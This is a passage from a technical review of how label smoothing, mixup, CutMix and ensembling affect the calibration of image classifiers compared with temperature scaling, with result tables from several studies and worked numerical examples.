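For two classes, Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measure the effect with the score

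D = average of [(y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted probability of one class, and y is 1 if that class is correct and 0 if not. The first term is the actual squared error, and the second is the squared error we would expect if p were right. D is zero for a calibrated network, and lower values mean less confidence for the same squared error. Averaging the members' predictions lowers D by twice their variance. For example, if two networks differ by 0.2 on every input, D drops by 0.02. So if calibrated networks differ at all, their average is not calibrated, even if they always predict the same class.

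Rahaman and Thiery also tested this on the full CIFAR-100 dataset with ResNets trained without mixup:

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.78 |
| Single networks after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.86 |

Averaging lowered the ECE of the overconfident networks but raised that of the nearly calibrated ones sixfold. The ensemble of overconfident networks had probably become underconfident too. Its members' average confidence was at most about 0.81, so the ensemble could be overconfident by no more than about 0.02 on average, which is too little to explain its ECE of 0.059.

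### Mixup makes ensembles underconfident

Researchers had found that mixup and ensembles each improve calibration, but Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, found that combining them improved accuracy and worsened calibration. They used a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Their deep ensembles contained four separately trained networks. They also tested BatchEnsemble, whose four members share most of their weights, and MC dropout, which runs one network 20 times with different parts randomly switched off.

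The table gives the ECE for two kinds of ensemble. The last column is for CAMixup, their correction.

| Dataset | Ensemble | No mixup | Mixup | CAMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BatchEnsemble | 0.018 | 0.064 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 0.008 | 0.062 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-100 | BatchEnsemble | 0.028 | 0.097 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 0.021 | 0.094 | 0.052 |
| ImageNet | BatchEnsemble | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.015 |

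Mixup raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points in these five cases. It also at least tripled ECE on the two CIFAR datasets but barely changed ECE on ImageNet.

Reliability diagrams for CIFAR-100 show that the error came from underconfidence. A single network trained with mixup was already underconfident, and a BatchEnsemble trained with mixup was more so. Wen and colleagues used α = 1 on the CIFAR datasets because it gave the best results in their search, but this value often makes single networks underconfident too. With a smaller α, the ensemble might have lowered confidence without becoming as underconfident.

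They attribute this to the soft labels. A single overconfident network needs something to lower its confidence, but disagreement between an ensemble's members already lowers the ensemble's confidence. In support of this explanation, label smoothing also raised the ECE of all three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10, especially at strengths of 0.2 or more.

Another test used AugMix, which blends several altered versions of one image and leaves its label unchanged. BatchEnsembles trained with AugMix had an ECE of 0.010 on CIFAR-10 and 0.030 on CIFAR-100. Adding mixup raised these to 0.017 and 0.042. But soft labels may not be the only cause of higher ECE, because AugMix alone raised the ECE of deep ensembles on CIFAR-100 from 0.021 to 0.051.

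### Applying mixup only to overconfident classes

CAMixup (confidence-adjusted mixup) turns mixup on or off separately for each class. After every epoch, it compares each class's average confidence and accuracy on held-out images. If confidence is at least as high as accuracy, the class gets mixup in the next epoch. Otherwise, its images stay unmixed.

On CIFAR-10, CAMixup applied mixup to easy classes such as cars and ships in fewer than 10% of the 250 epochs, and to cats and dogs in more than 80%. It kept nearly all of mixup's accuracy gain, losing at most about 0.2 percentage points. It brought BatchEnsemble's ECE below the level without mixup on all three datasets. It only partly corrected the calibration of deep ensembles, whose ECE on CIFAR-100 was still more than twice what it had been without mixup.

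The underconfidence did help on corrupted images, where networks tend to be overconfident. On CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, mixup cut BatchEnsemble's ECE from 0.129 to 0.093. CAMixup kept most of this improvement, with an ECE of 0.097.

### Rescaling the whole ensemble

Rahaman and Thiery leave mixup on, average the networks' probabilities, and then correct the ensemble's confidence by fitting a single temperature to the average. They focused mainly on small datasets, where mixup helps most and training many networks is practical. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a single ResNet-18 had an ECE of 0.207 without mixup and 0.070 with it, but an ensemble of 30 mixup networks had an ECE of 0.139.

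Most of that increase came from the first few networks, as their experiment with different ensemble sizes shows:

| Networks averaged | ECE | ECE after scaling | Brier score | Brier score after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.073 | – | 0.464 | – |
| 4 | 0.124 | 0.034 | 0.440 | 0.415 |
| 8 | 0.134 | 0.030 | 0.435 | 0.410 |
| 15 | 0.139 | 0.032 | 0.432 | 0.406 |

The Brier score improved as ECE got worse, so the larger ensembles gave better probabilities overall even though they were underconfident. In all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best temperature was below 1, which means the ensemble's confidence had to be raised.

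On the full CIFAR-100 dataset, averaging the networks' predictions before temperature scaling gave a much lower ECE (0.034) than scaling each network first (0.132). Scaling every network by one shared temperature, chosen by checking the averaged result, worked about as well as averaging first. This leaves each network slightly overconfident, by about the amount that averaging will remove.

Fifty held-out images were enough to fit the temperature on CIFAR-10, although the 30-network ensemble's ECE then varied considerably with the choice of images (mean 0.033, standard deviation 0.019). Fitting the temperature to training images did not work, even with extra mixup applied to them.

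Scaling also helped on images with added noise, where it cut the ensemble's ECE from 0.151 to 0.017. However, Wen and colleagues found that adding temperature scaling to CAMixup lowered ECE on ordinary test images but not on corrupted ones.

### Soft targets in a standard training recipe

Many developers combine soft-target methods without building an ensemble, because standard training recipes include several of them. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) describes a recipe for ImageNet networks in torchvision, a widely used library of image models. The recipe uses label smoothing with ε = 0.1, mixup with α = 0.2 and CutMix with α = 1.

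CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and weights their labels by the area each image fills. If a piece of a dog photograph covers 30% of a cat photograph, the target is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. The recipe applies either mixup or CutMix, with equal probability, and smooths the resulting labels.

The table shows how the accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose as PyTorch added each step.

| Step | Accuracy | Gain in percentage points |
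|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 76.13% | – |
| Larger batches and a new learning-rate schedule | 76.49% | 0.36 |
| TrivialAugment (random image changes) | 76.81% | 0.31 |
| Training for 600 epochs instead of 90 | 78.61% | 1.80 |
| Erasing random patches | 78.80% | 0.19 |
| Label smoothing | 79.11% | 0.32 |
| Mixup | 79.23% | 0.12 |
| CutMix | 79.51% | 0.28 |
| Retuned weight decay | 80.04% | 0.53 |
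| Smaller training images | 80.20% | 0.16 |
| Averaging weights over training | 80.45% | 0.25 |
| Resizing test images differently | 80.67% | 0.22 |
| Repeating images within a batch | 80.86% | 0.18 |

The three soft-target methods added 0.71 points, about 15% of the total gain. The PyTorch team warns that the table simplifies a much less orderly search. The gains also depend on the order of the steps, since longer training would have helped much less without the stronger augmentation. A parallel recipe in *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) reached 80.4% with the same architecture.

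PyTorch reports the network's accuracy but not its calibration. The training targets suggest that the network could be underconfident. On average, the image with the larger share of a blend gets about 0.90 of the label under mixup and about 0.75 under CutMix. Averaging these two values and applying label smoothing gives a target of about 0.74, below the network's accuracy of 0.81. But test images are not blended, so the network may be more confident about them than about the blends.

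PyTorch also found that values of ε from about 0.05 to 0.15 gave similar accuracy, so accuracy was again a poor guide to the right amount of smoothing.

### Do these recipes explain underconfident image models?

Training with soft targets is a plausible cause of the underconfidence in recent ImageNet models, but the evidence is mostly correlational. Controlled experiments on smaller datasets show that label smoothing or mixup alone can make a network underconfident. Comparisons of the ImageNet models usually change several things at once.

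Vishniakov and colleagues, for example, compared label-trained and CLIP models and found that the label-trained ViT was underconfident. That ViT was a DeiT3, whose training recipe combined CutMix with label smoothing. The result is consistent with the recipe causing the underconfidence, but the CLIP models also differed in training data and objective.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared 523 ImageNet classifiers, including ViTs from seven training recipes. Three recipes produced ViTs that were exceptionally well calibrated and whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones especially well. CutMix was used in all of the other four recipes but in none of these three. Label smoothing doesn't explain the difference, since six of the seven recipes used it at about the same strength.

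Galil and colleagues doubt that augmentation is responsible, because two of the three successful recipes used no advanced augmentation. Augmentation therefore can't explain the success of those two, but CutMix could still have harmed the other four recipes. The comparison can't show whether it did, because the successful recipes also used larger batches and dropout, unlike the others. A high ECE also doesn't show that a model is underconfident.

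Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) offer a rival explanation, based on architecture, in *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*. They found that a ResNet-50 was overconfident on ImageNet, while a ViT and a Swin Transformer were underconfident. When they changed images in small, equal steps, the output of the last hidden layer moved in a nearly straight line in the ResNet, but often followed a curve at first in the transformers. They argue that the point where the predicted class changes is closer than these curves make it look, and that this closeness explains the transformers' low confidence.

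Some of their own results suggest that training matters too. DeiT-Ti, a small transformer, was underconfident, but a version trained with the help of a convolutional network's predictions was overconfident. ConvNeXt behaved like the transformers, although it is convolutional. Kim and colleagues left the effect of training recipes to future work. Their underconfident ViT-B/16 has the same basic design as the one Hekler and colleagues found overconfident, so architecture alone can't determine whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

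Pretraining is another possible cause. Galil and colleagues compared eight pairs of DeiT3 models with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21k and found an average ECE difference of only 0.01. They describe the pairs as otherwise identical, but the training settings they list for the two recipes also differ in label smoothing, mixup and the loss function, so opposing effects could have cancelled out.

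*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) provides a cleaner test of label smoothing by changing only that ingredient and keeping the architecture fixed. On images of the digestive tract, removing label smoothing with ε = 0.05 raised ECE from 0.025 to 0.045 for a ResNet-50 and from 0.039 to 0.050 for a ViT. On this dataset, mild smoothing corrected overconfidence without making the models underconfident enough to raise ECE. We can infer little from this result about recipes that add mixup and CutMix.

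Comparing torchvision's old and new ResNet-50 weights would hold the architecture and dataset fixed, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of the soft targets. The new recipe trains for more than six times as many epochs with a fifth of the weight decay, and both changes tend to raise confidence. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to retrain the same network with each soft-target method removed in turn and report signed ECE as well as accuracy.

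## Is softening the targets better than rescaling confidence after training?

Softening the targets is usually not better than rescaling if the only goal is calibration. On ordinary image datasets, a network trained on one-hot targets and then temperature-scaled tends to have a lower ECE than one trained with label smoothing or standard mixup, even if the second network is also temperature-scaled. The case for soft targets is stronger when classes overlap or when mixup also makes the network more accurate.

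Many papers compare a network trained on soft targets with one trained on one-hot targets, without rescaling the second network's confidence. Temperature scaling can correct that confidence without retraining the network or changing its predicted classes, so a fair comparison fits a temperature to both networks.

### What scaling alone achieves

Müller and colleagues reported results for temperature scaling alongside those for label smoothing. The table shows ECE, with the fitted temperature or smoothing strength in brackets.

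| Task and network | One-hot | One-hot + scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 0.150 | 0.021 (T = 1.9) | 0.024 (ε = 0.05) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 (T = 1.4) | 0.035 (ε = 0.1) |
| English–German translation, Transformer | 0.056 | 0.018 (T = 1.13) | 0.019 (ε = 0.1) |

Scaling did slightly better than label smoothing on CIFAR-100 and translation, and clearly better on ImageNet, where ε was not tuned much. The table has no column for label smoothing plus scaling, but on the translation task, the other temperatures tried for the smoothed network made its calibration worse.

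In translation, label smoothing also had a benefit largely unrelated to calibration. The smoothed network translated better than the one-hot network did at any temperature, although the one-hot network always had the lower NLL.

### Label smoothing after scaling

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) reported the missing results in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a ResNet-32 on three image datasets and a small convolutional network on news in 20 categories, five times each. For label smoothing, they tried five strengths from 0.01 to 0.09 and kept the one with the lowest test-set ECE before scaling.

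| Dataset | ε | One-hot ECE | One-hot + scaling | Smoothed ECE | Smoothed + scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.09 | 0.195 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| News in 20 categories | 0.09 | 0.208 | 0.031 | 0.059 | 0.052 |

Label smoothing had a lower ECE than one-hot cross-entropy on all four datasets before temperature scaling, but after scaling it had a higher ECE on three and tied on CIFAR-100. Scaling changed the smoothed networks very little, with temperatures between 0.96 and 1.11, compared with 1.8 to 4.2 for the one-hot networks. After scaling, focal loss also had a higher ECE than one-hot cross-entropy on all four datasets, as did a penalty on the size of the logits on three.

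These smoothing strengths were the best without scaling, and a weaker one might work better with scaling. Results in the appendix to the 2023 study of mixup by Wang and colleagues largely address this objection. They cover label smoothing with ε = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for two ResNets on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After scaling, the smoothed network had a higher ECE than the one-hot network in 17 of the 18 comparisons, and in the other its ECE was lower by 0.0003.

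After scaling, the smoothed networks never had a lower NLL than the one-hot network, even when they were more accurate. With a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, label smoothing at ε = 0.1 raised accuracy from 76.1% to 76.7% but also raised NLL from 0.89 to 1.07.

### Why scaling does less for a smoothed network

Wang, Feng and Zhang's explanation is that label smoothing removes information about which examples are hard, and a single temperature can't put it back.

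Suppose a two-class dataset has equal numbers of easy images, which a network gets right 95% of the time, and hard images, which it gets right 73% of the time. After one-hot training, the two logits might differ by 12 on easy images and 4 on hard ones. Confidence would then be far too high on both, at 0.99999 and 0.98, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 4 would lower it to the correct 0.95 and 0.73.

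After label smoothing, the distances might be 2.2 and 2.0, giving confidences of 0.90 and 0.88. These are harder to correct by rescaling, although they look more reasonable. A temperature of 1.25 lowers them to 0.85 and 0.83. Their average is right, but the confidence is too low for the easy images and too high for the hard ones. If both values fall in one bin, the ECE is zero despite these errors. They do raise the NLL, to 0.43, compared with 0.39 for the rescaled one-hot network.

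Wang, Feng and Zhang looked for this effect in real networks by recording when the network learned each training image, meaning the epoch after which it always classified that image correctly. Networks tend to learn hard images late. With one-hot targets, the highest logits covered a wide range, and images learned early were still partly distinguishable from those learned late. With label smoothing, the highest logits fell within a narrow range and differed little between the two groups.

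The damage comes from easy and hard images overlapping within the narrow range, not from the narrowness itself, since a temperature below 1 would widen the range again. The histograms cover only training images, so they aren't direct evidence of what happens on new ones.

A second experiment used test images to choose the temperature that gave the lowest test ECE at every epoch. For smoothed networks, this best ECE began to rise around epoch 10 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and after the first cut in the learning rate on the other two datasets. With larger ε, it rose earlier and further. The paper suggests that the network is fitting the hard images at this stage while smoothing holds down its confidence on the easy ones, so its confidence on the two groups converges.

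If holding confidence down destroys useful information, pushing it up might preserve more. This idea was tested with an inverse focal loss, −(1 + p)^γ ln p, which gives extra weight to examples the network already classifies with high confidence. Before temperature scaling, this loss generally made overconfidence worse. After scaling, it had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but cross-entropy did well on SVHN, and ordinary focal loss with γ = 1 was best on the news articles. There was also no clear trend when histogram binning replaced temperature scaling. These results modestly support the explanation, but they don't justify making networks as overconfident as possible.

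### Mixup after scaling

Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on mixup in 2023, using ResNets with 18, 50, 110 and 152 layers, four datasets and three values of α. Before scaling, mixup had a lower ECE than one-hot training in 29 of the 48 comparisons. After scaling, it had a higher ECE in 39, a lower one in seven and the same in two. The table shows the ECE of the ResNet-50 before and after scaling.

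| Dataset | One-hot | Mixup, α = 0.1 | Mixup, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.027 → 0.009 | 0.019 → 0.010 | 0.137 → 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.040 → 0.008 | 0.022 → 0.011 | 0.115 → 0.009 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 → 0.024 | 0.066 → 0.019 | 0.074 → 0.027 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.205 → 0.012 | 0.075 → 0.013 | 0.074 → 0.017 |

After scaling, mixup at α = 0.1 still did better on CIFAR-100 with all four ResNets. Elsewhere it usually did worse, but by amounts few users would notice. Nearly all the differences after scaling were below 0.01.

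On Tiny-ImageNet, networks trained on one-hot targets and then scaled were about as well calibrated as ECE can detect. A perfectly calibrated network whose confidences were spread evenly over 15 bins would have an ECE of about 0.012 on 10,000 test images by chance, and the four scaled one-hot networks had 0.012 to 0.014. On CIFAR-10, ECE can understate mixup's disadvantage, depending on how predictions are binned. With bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, the ResNet-50's calibration error after scaling was 0.007 with one-hot training and 0.020 with mixup at α = 0.1.

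Mixup does better when judged by NLL. In the appendix, it had a lower NLL than one-hot training after scaling in all 12 comparisons on CIFAR-100, where it also made the networks more accurate. For the ResNet-50, NLL fell from 0.98 to about 0.90. On SVHN, mixup never lowered NLL, and on Tiny-ImageNet it made the two largest networks less accurate and raised their NLL. So mixup can give better probabilities overall even though its confidence is slightly less well calibrated. Label smoothing did worse on both measures in the same experiments.

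Wang and colleagues blame the softening of the labels. When they trained networks on separate parts of mixup, the two versions with softened labels had by far the highest ECE after scaling. On CIFAR-100, their ECE was on average 0.022 and 0.016 above that of one-hot training. The two versions that mixed images but kept one-hot labels were 0.007 and 0.005 below it. Their ECE was also lower than that of one-hot training on SVHN and CIFAR-10, but not on Tiny-ImageNet. However, these two versions lost most or all of mixup's gain in accuracy.

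### Mixup inference in training

To keep the accuracy without softening the labels, Wang and colleagues propose mixup inference in training, or MIT. It mixes the same two images twice, with different weights λ₁ and λ₂, and runs the network on both blends to get logits z₁ and z₂. If logits change in a straight line as one image turns into the other, then

z₁ = λ₁ z_a + (1 − λ₁) z_b

z₂ = λ₂ z_a + (1 − λ₂) z_b

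where z_a and z_b are the logits for the two original images. Solving these equations gives

z_a = [(1 − λ₂) z₁ − (1 − λ₁) z₂] / (λ₁ − λ₂)

z_b = [λ₁ z₂ − λ₂ z₁] / (λ₁ − λ₂)

For example, suppose we mix a cat photograph and a dog photograph twice, with a weight of 0.8 on the cat in the first blend and 0.2 in the second, and the network gives the blends cat logits of 2.6 and 1.4. The recovered cat logits are 3.0 for the cat photograph and 1.0 for the dog photograph. The network then trains on each photograph's recovered logits with that photograph's one-hot label.

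Dividing by λ₁ − λ₂ magnifies any error when the weights are close together, so the preferred version keeps them more than 0.5 apart. It also repeats the mixing and unmixing after each block of layers. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, this version reached 77.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.020 after scaling, compared with 73.9% and 0.024 for one-hot training and 77.8% and 0.027 for mixup at α = 1. Averaged over the tested networks, MIT was more accurate than one-hot training and had a slightly lower ECE after scaling on each of the four datasets.

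MIT needs temperature scaling because it trains on one-hot labels, which leaves networks poorly calibrated. Ni and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.117 before scaling for a ResNet-110 trained with MIT on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.054 for mixup. They also found that training with MIT took 1.8 to 1.9 times as long as ordinary one-hot training, because each pair of images needs two passes through the network.

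Bouniot and colleagues later compared MIT and several forms of mixup before and after scaling, using a ResNet-101 and four runs per method. The table gives each method's ECE after scaling.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Mixup | 0.015 | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| MIT | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| RankMixup | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
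| RegMixup | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.008 |
| Mixing similar images more strongly | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

Standard mixup was again less well calibrated than one-hot training on all three datasets. MIT was again more accurate than one-hot training, but it was less well calibrated on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so its calibration advantage in the original experiments may not be reliable.

Bouniot and colleagues' own method, in the last row, mixes the labels as well as the images, yet it had a lower ECE than one-hot training on all three datasets, and higher accuracy. Softened labels therefore don't always make a network harder to calibrate, although this method probably softens fewer of them than standard mixup does.

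### When classes overlap

The strongest theoretical argument for soft targets comes from Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*. They prove that when classes overlap, no single temperature can correct the confidence of a network that has fitted every training label, but training with a modified form of mixup can keep the calibration error bounded.

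Their simplest example has one-dimensional inputs and K classes arranged in pairs. The inputs of each class are spread evenly over an interval of length 1. The two intervals in a pair overlap, and different pairs lie far apart. An input in the overlap is equally likely to belong to either class, but each training example has only one label. A network that fits all the labels is therefore certain of one class near one training example and of the other class near the next.

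Suppose the network follows the nearest training example, giving its class a high logit and all other classes the same low one. Scaling can lower the top class's probability in the overlap to the correct 0.5. The other 0.5 should go entirely to the partner class, but scaling spreads it over all K − 1 remaining classes. The partner gets only 0.056 with ten classes and 0.005 with 100. The lowest NLL that scaling can reach in the overlap is

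ln 2 + ½ ln(K − 1)

The true probabilities would give a loss of ln 2. The excess over ln 2 is 1.1 with ten classes and 2.3 with 100, and it keeps growing with the number of classes. A temperature that gives the right confidence in the overlap also lowers confidence to 0.5 outside it, where the label is certain.

Chidambaram and Ge prove a general version of this result. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the network's. They show that this error grows at least in proportion to the size of the overlap times ln K. This holds even if we choose the temperature using the true probabilities, so more held-out data would not help.

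Mixup avoids the problem because almost every point in the overlap lies between training examples of both classes. Blends of these examples land there with both labels, and the mixup loss is lowest when the network gives each of the two classes a substantial probability. The error then stays below a constant that doesn't depend on the number of classes or how much they overlap. The constant need not be small, so the theorem shows that mixup avoids the worst failure, but not that its probabilities are well calibrated.

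The result for one-hot training requires the network to separate the labelled class clearly from the rest, and its logits to change little near each training example. Both conditions seem realistic. In Chidambaram and Ge's ResNeXt-50 on CIFAR-10, the highest logit on training images averaged 14.6 and the second-highest 0.4. The gap between the two logits was nearly the same for inputs a short distance from a training image.

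The result for mixup needs stronger assumptions. Classes that don't overlap must be far apart, and the method may mix only examples that are fairly close together. With d-dimensional inputs, it must also mix d + 1 examples at a time, because the lines between pairs of points take up no volume in the input space. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so each blend would need 3,073 images. Chidambaram and Ge conjecture that mixing two examples at a time is enough for real neural networks.

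### The label-noise experiments

They created overlap in real datasets by pairing each class with another and giving a fraction of its training images the partner's label. They trained ResNeXt-50 networks for 200 epochs, long enough to fit the training labels, with no weight decay and no data augmentation other than mixup. The table shows results after temperature scaling. The last column is ln K, the NLL of giving each of the K classes the same probability.

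| Dataset | Noise | ECE, one-hot | ECE, mixup | NLL, one-hot | NLL, mixup | NLL, equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.226 | 0.067 | 2.01 | 0.82 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 0.354 | 0.089 | 3.21 | 1.30 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0.554 | 0.164 | 5.95 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 0.437 | 0.068 | 5.50 | 2.45 | 4.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25% | 0.489 | 0.064 | 6.38 | 2.98 | 4.61 |
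| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 0.585 | 0.062 | 8.02 | 3.54 | 4.61 |
| SVHN | 0% | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 2.30 |
| SVHN | 25% | 0.207 | 0.095 | 1.68 | 0.86 | 2.30 |
| SVHN | 50% | 0.480 | 0.120 | 4.18 | 1.50 | 2.30 |

Mixup had a much lower ECE everywhere except on clean SVHN, and its advantage in NLL grew as the noise increased. Greater accuracy explains some of this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not on SVHN, where the one-hot networks made fewer mistakes.

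But the experiments seem to understate how much temperature scaling can help. As the temperature rises, all classes approach the same probability and NLL approaches ln K, whatever the labels are. A well-fitted temperature should therefore not leave NLL far above ln K. Yet after scaling, the one-hot networks' NLL was above ln K in six of the nine rows, including CIFAR-100 with no added noise. In another experiment, on artificial data with two overlapping classes, their NLL after scaling was as high as 4.30, although a large enough temperature would have lowered it to about 0.69. Scaling also lowered NLL by roughly 9% in every row of the table, which suggests that the fitting procedure barely changed the temperature.

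Chidambaram and Ge suggest a different reason for the small benefit, which is that their networks were trained without the weight decay and data augmentation used in earlier studies where scaling worked well. That probably explains why the one-hot networks were so badly calibrated before scaling, but it doesn't explain an NLL above ln K after scaling. The theorem doesn't depend on these experiments, but we can't use them to judge how large its effect is in practice.

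### Choosing between them

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of metric. In the overlap example, a scaled network that gives its top class a probability of 0.5 is right half the time, so its ECE there is zero. But it still gives the partner class far too low a probability, which raises NLL and the Kullback–Leibler divergence but not ECE. Low ECE after scaling is therefore compatible with Chidambaram and Ge's theorem. The difference between these metrics matters to anyone who uses more than the top class's probability.

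The excess, ½ ln(K − 1), also depends on the number of classes, K. With two classes it is zero, because all the probability taken from the top class goes to the other one. The excess is small when there are few classes, which may be why one temperature, fitted to the human answers, worked fairly well in Tao, Luo and colleagues' test on ChaosNLI, which has only three possible answers. Scaling is most likely to fall short when there are many classes and people or labelling processes confuse specific pairs of them, such as similar species of bird.

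Temperature scaling needs labelled held-out data, but not much. Wang, Feng and Zhang got low ECEs from small validation sets, and their one-hot networks kept lower ECEs than the smoothed ones with anywhere from 1,000 to 5,000 validation images. Choosing ε or α well also needs held-out data, plus a full training run for each value tried. Wang, Feng and Zhang also found that the best ε kept falling as they enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set from 3,000 to 40,000 images. Without any held-out labels, a developer can still use a standard amount of smoothing, at the risk of making the network underconfident.

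A developer with held-out data can choose the training method for its accuracy and correct the confidence afterwards. In Bouniot and colleagues' experiments on Tiny-ImageNet, RegMixup was the most accurate method, and temperature scaling cut its ECE from 0.102 to 0.008, half the ECE of the scaled one-hot network. This approach is riskier with label smoothing, because networks trained with it often still had a higher NLL after scaling, even when they were more accurate.

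## What do soft targets cost?

Label smoothing makes a network's confidence worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and mixup may do so too. Correcting confidence after training works only if confidence still separates the two. Soft targets can also make a network a worse teacher for smaller networks and worse at detecting images that belong to none of its classes, but experimental results differ on how often this happens.

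### Calibration and ranking

ECE doesn't depend on which predictions in a bin are wrong. Suppose three networks classify the same ten images and each gets seven right. Networks A and B produce the same ten confidences, which range from 0.66 to 0.74 and average 0.70, but assign them to different images.

| Network | Confidence in the seven right answers | Confidence in the three wrong answers | ECE (five bins) | Mistakes left after declining the three least confident |
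|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.66, 0.67, 0.68 | 0 | 0 of 7 |
| B | 0.66 to 0.71 | 0.72, 0.73, 0.74 | 0 | 3 of 7 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0 of 7 |

A and B are equally well calibrated, but only A's confidence helps a doctor decide which cases to review. C is badly overconfident but ranks its answers perfectly.

Temperature scaling can lower C's confidence, but it does little for B because it mostly leaves the predictions in the same order of confidence. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) reports that temperature scaling hardly improved how well a network's confidence separates its correct predictions from its mistakes, and that several popular calibration methods made this separation worse, including on ImageNet.

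### Selective classification

In selective classification, a network gives no answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the error rate on those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it should also lower risk if confidence is informative.

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 and a small ViT on ImageNet. They also trained DeepLabV3+, which classifies every pixel of an image, on Cityscapes street scenes. For each network, they changed only ε between runs. They left out mixup and CutMix, which would also have softened the labels.

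When the networks answered every input, smoothing sometimes lowered the error rate slightly. As they answered fewer inputs, the one-hot networks soon had the lower error rate on those they did answer, and their advantage grew with the smoothing strength ε. If the user accepted an error rate of at most 1% on ImageNet, the smoothed networks could classify almost no images. In one street scene, both versions of DeepLabV3+ mistook part of the pavement for road, but the one-hot version was uncertain there while the smoothed version was highly confident.

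The damage was worse on unfamiliar-looking images. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, then kept each network's predictions for only the 9,088 images, a tenth of the total, on which it was most confident.

| ε | ResNet-50: sketches answered | ResNet-50: mistakes | ViT: sketches answered | ViT: mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,148 | 168 | 559 | 125 |
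| 0.1 | 1,666 | 470 | 859 | 260 |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 774 | 1,161 | 357 |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 905 | 1,470 | 548 |

At the usual smoothing strength of 0.1, the ResNet-50 made nearly three times as many mistakes and the ViT twice as many. Most of the ResNet-50's extra mistakes were on sketches, even though smoothing had lowered its error rate on the whole collection.

Smaller experiments with CIFAR-100, film reviews and two tables of customer data had similar results. The effect was weaker on the customer data, where the networks made so few mistakes that the risk estimates are noisy.

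### Why smoothing disturbs the ranking

At the population optimum, label smoothing would lower confidences without changing their ranking. The harm must therefore come from networks fitting some images better than others.

Xia and colleagues look for it in the gradients on the logits. If class k has the true probability π_k for an image, the gradient of the smoothed loss minus that of the one-hot loss is

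ε(π_k − 1/K)

For the class the network predicts, π_k is the probability that the prediction is right. Smoothing therefore pushes the highest logit down harder when the network is more likely to be right.

Suppose a ten-class network classifies two images, each with a confidence of 0.9, and is then trained with label smoothing at ε = 0.1. Smoothing adds a downward push of 0.085 to the highest logit if the prediction is right with probability 0.95, but only 0.04 if that probability is 0.5. It therefore tends to leave the less reliable prediction with the higher confidence.

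The same thing happens with individual training labels. The push on the network's top class is 0.09 downwards if that class matches the label, and 0.01 upwards if it doesn't. Zhou and colleagues' error amplification is the same effect, described for the labelled class instead of the top class.

This argument compares the two losses at the same logits, so it doesn't prove where a full training run will end. But Xia and colleagues found signs of the effect on images outside the training set. Among predictions with equal confidence, the smoothed networks' wrong answers had higher top logits than their right ones. In the ResNet-50 trained on one-hot labels, right and wrong answers had similar top logits.

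They suggest that label smoothing may explain why some very accurate published ImageNet models are poor at selective classification. It can't be the whole explanation, because in Galil and colleagues' comparison, at least two of the three training recipes whose ViTs separated right from wrong answers especially well also used label smoothing.

### Recovering the ranking

Since the top logit of a smoothed network carries information that its confidence doesn't, a different score can use it. Xia and colleagues tested logit normalisation, which Cattelan and Silva had proposed for networks in general. It subtracts the mean logit and then replaces confidence with

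max_k z_k / (Σ_k |z_k|^p)^(1/p)

where held-out data determine p, a whole number from 1 to 8.
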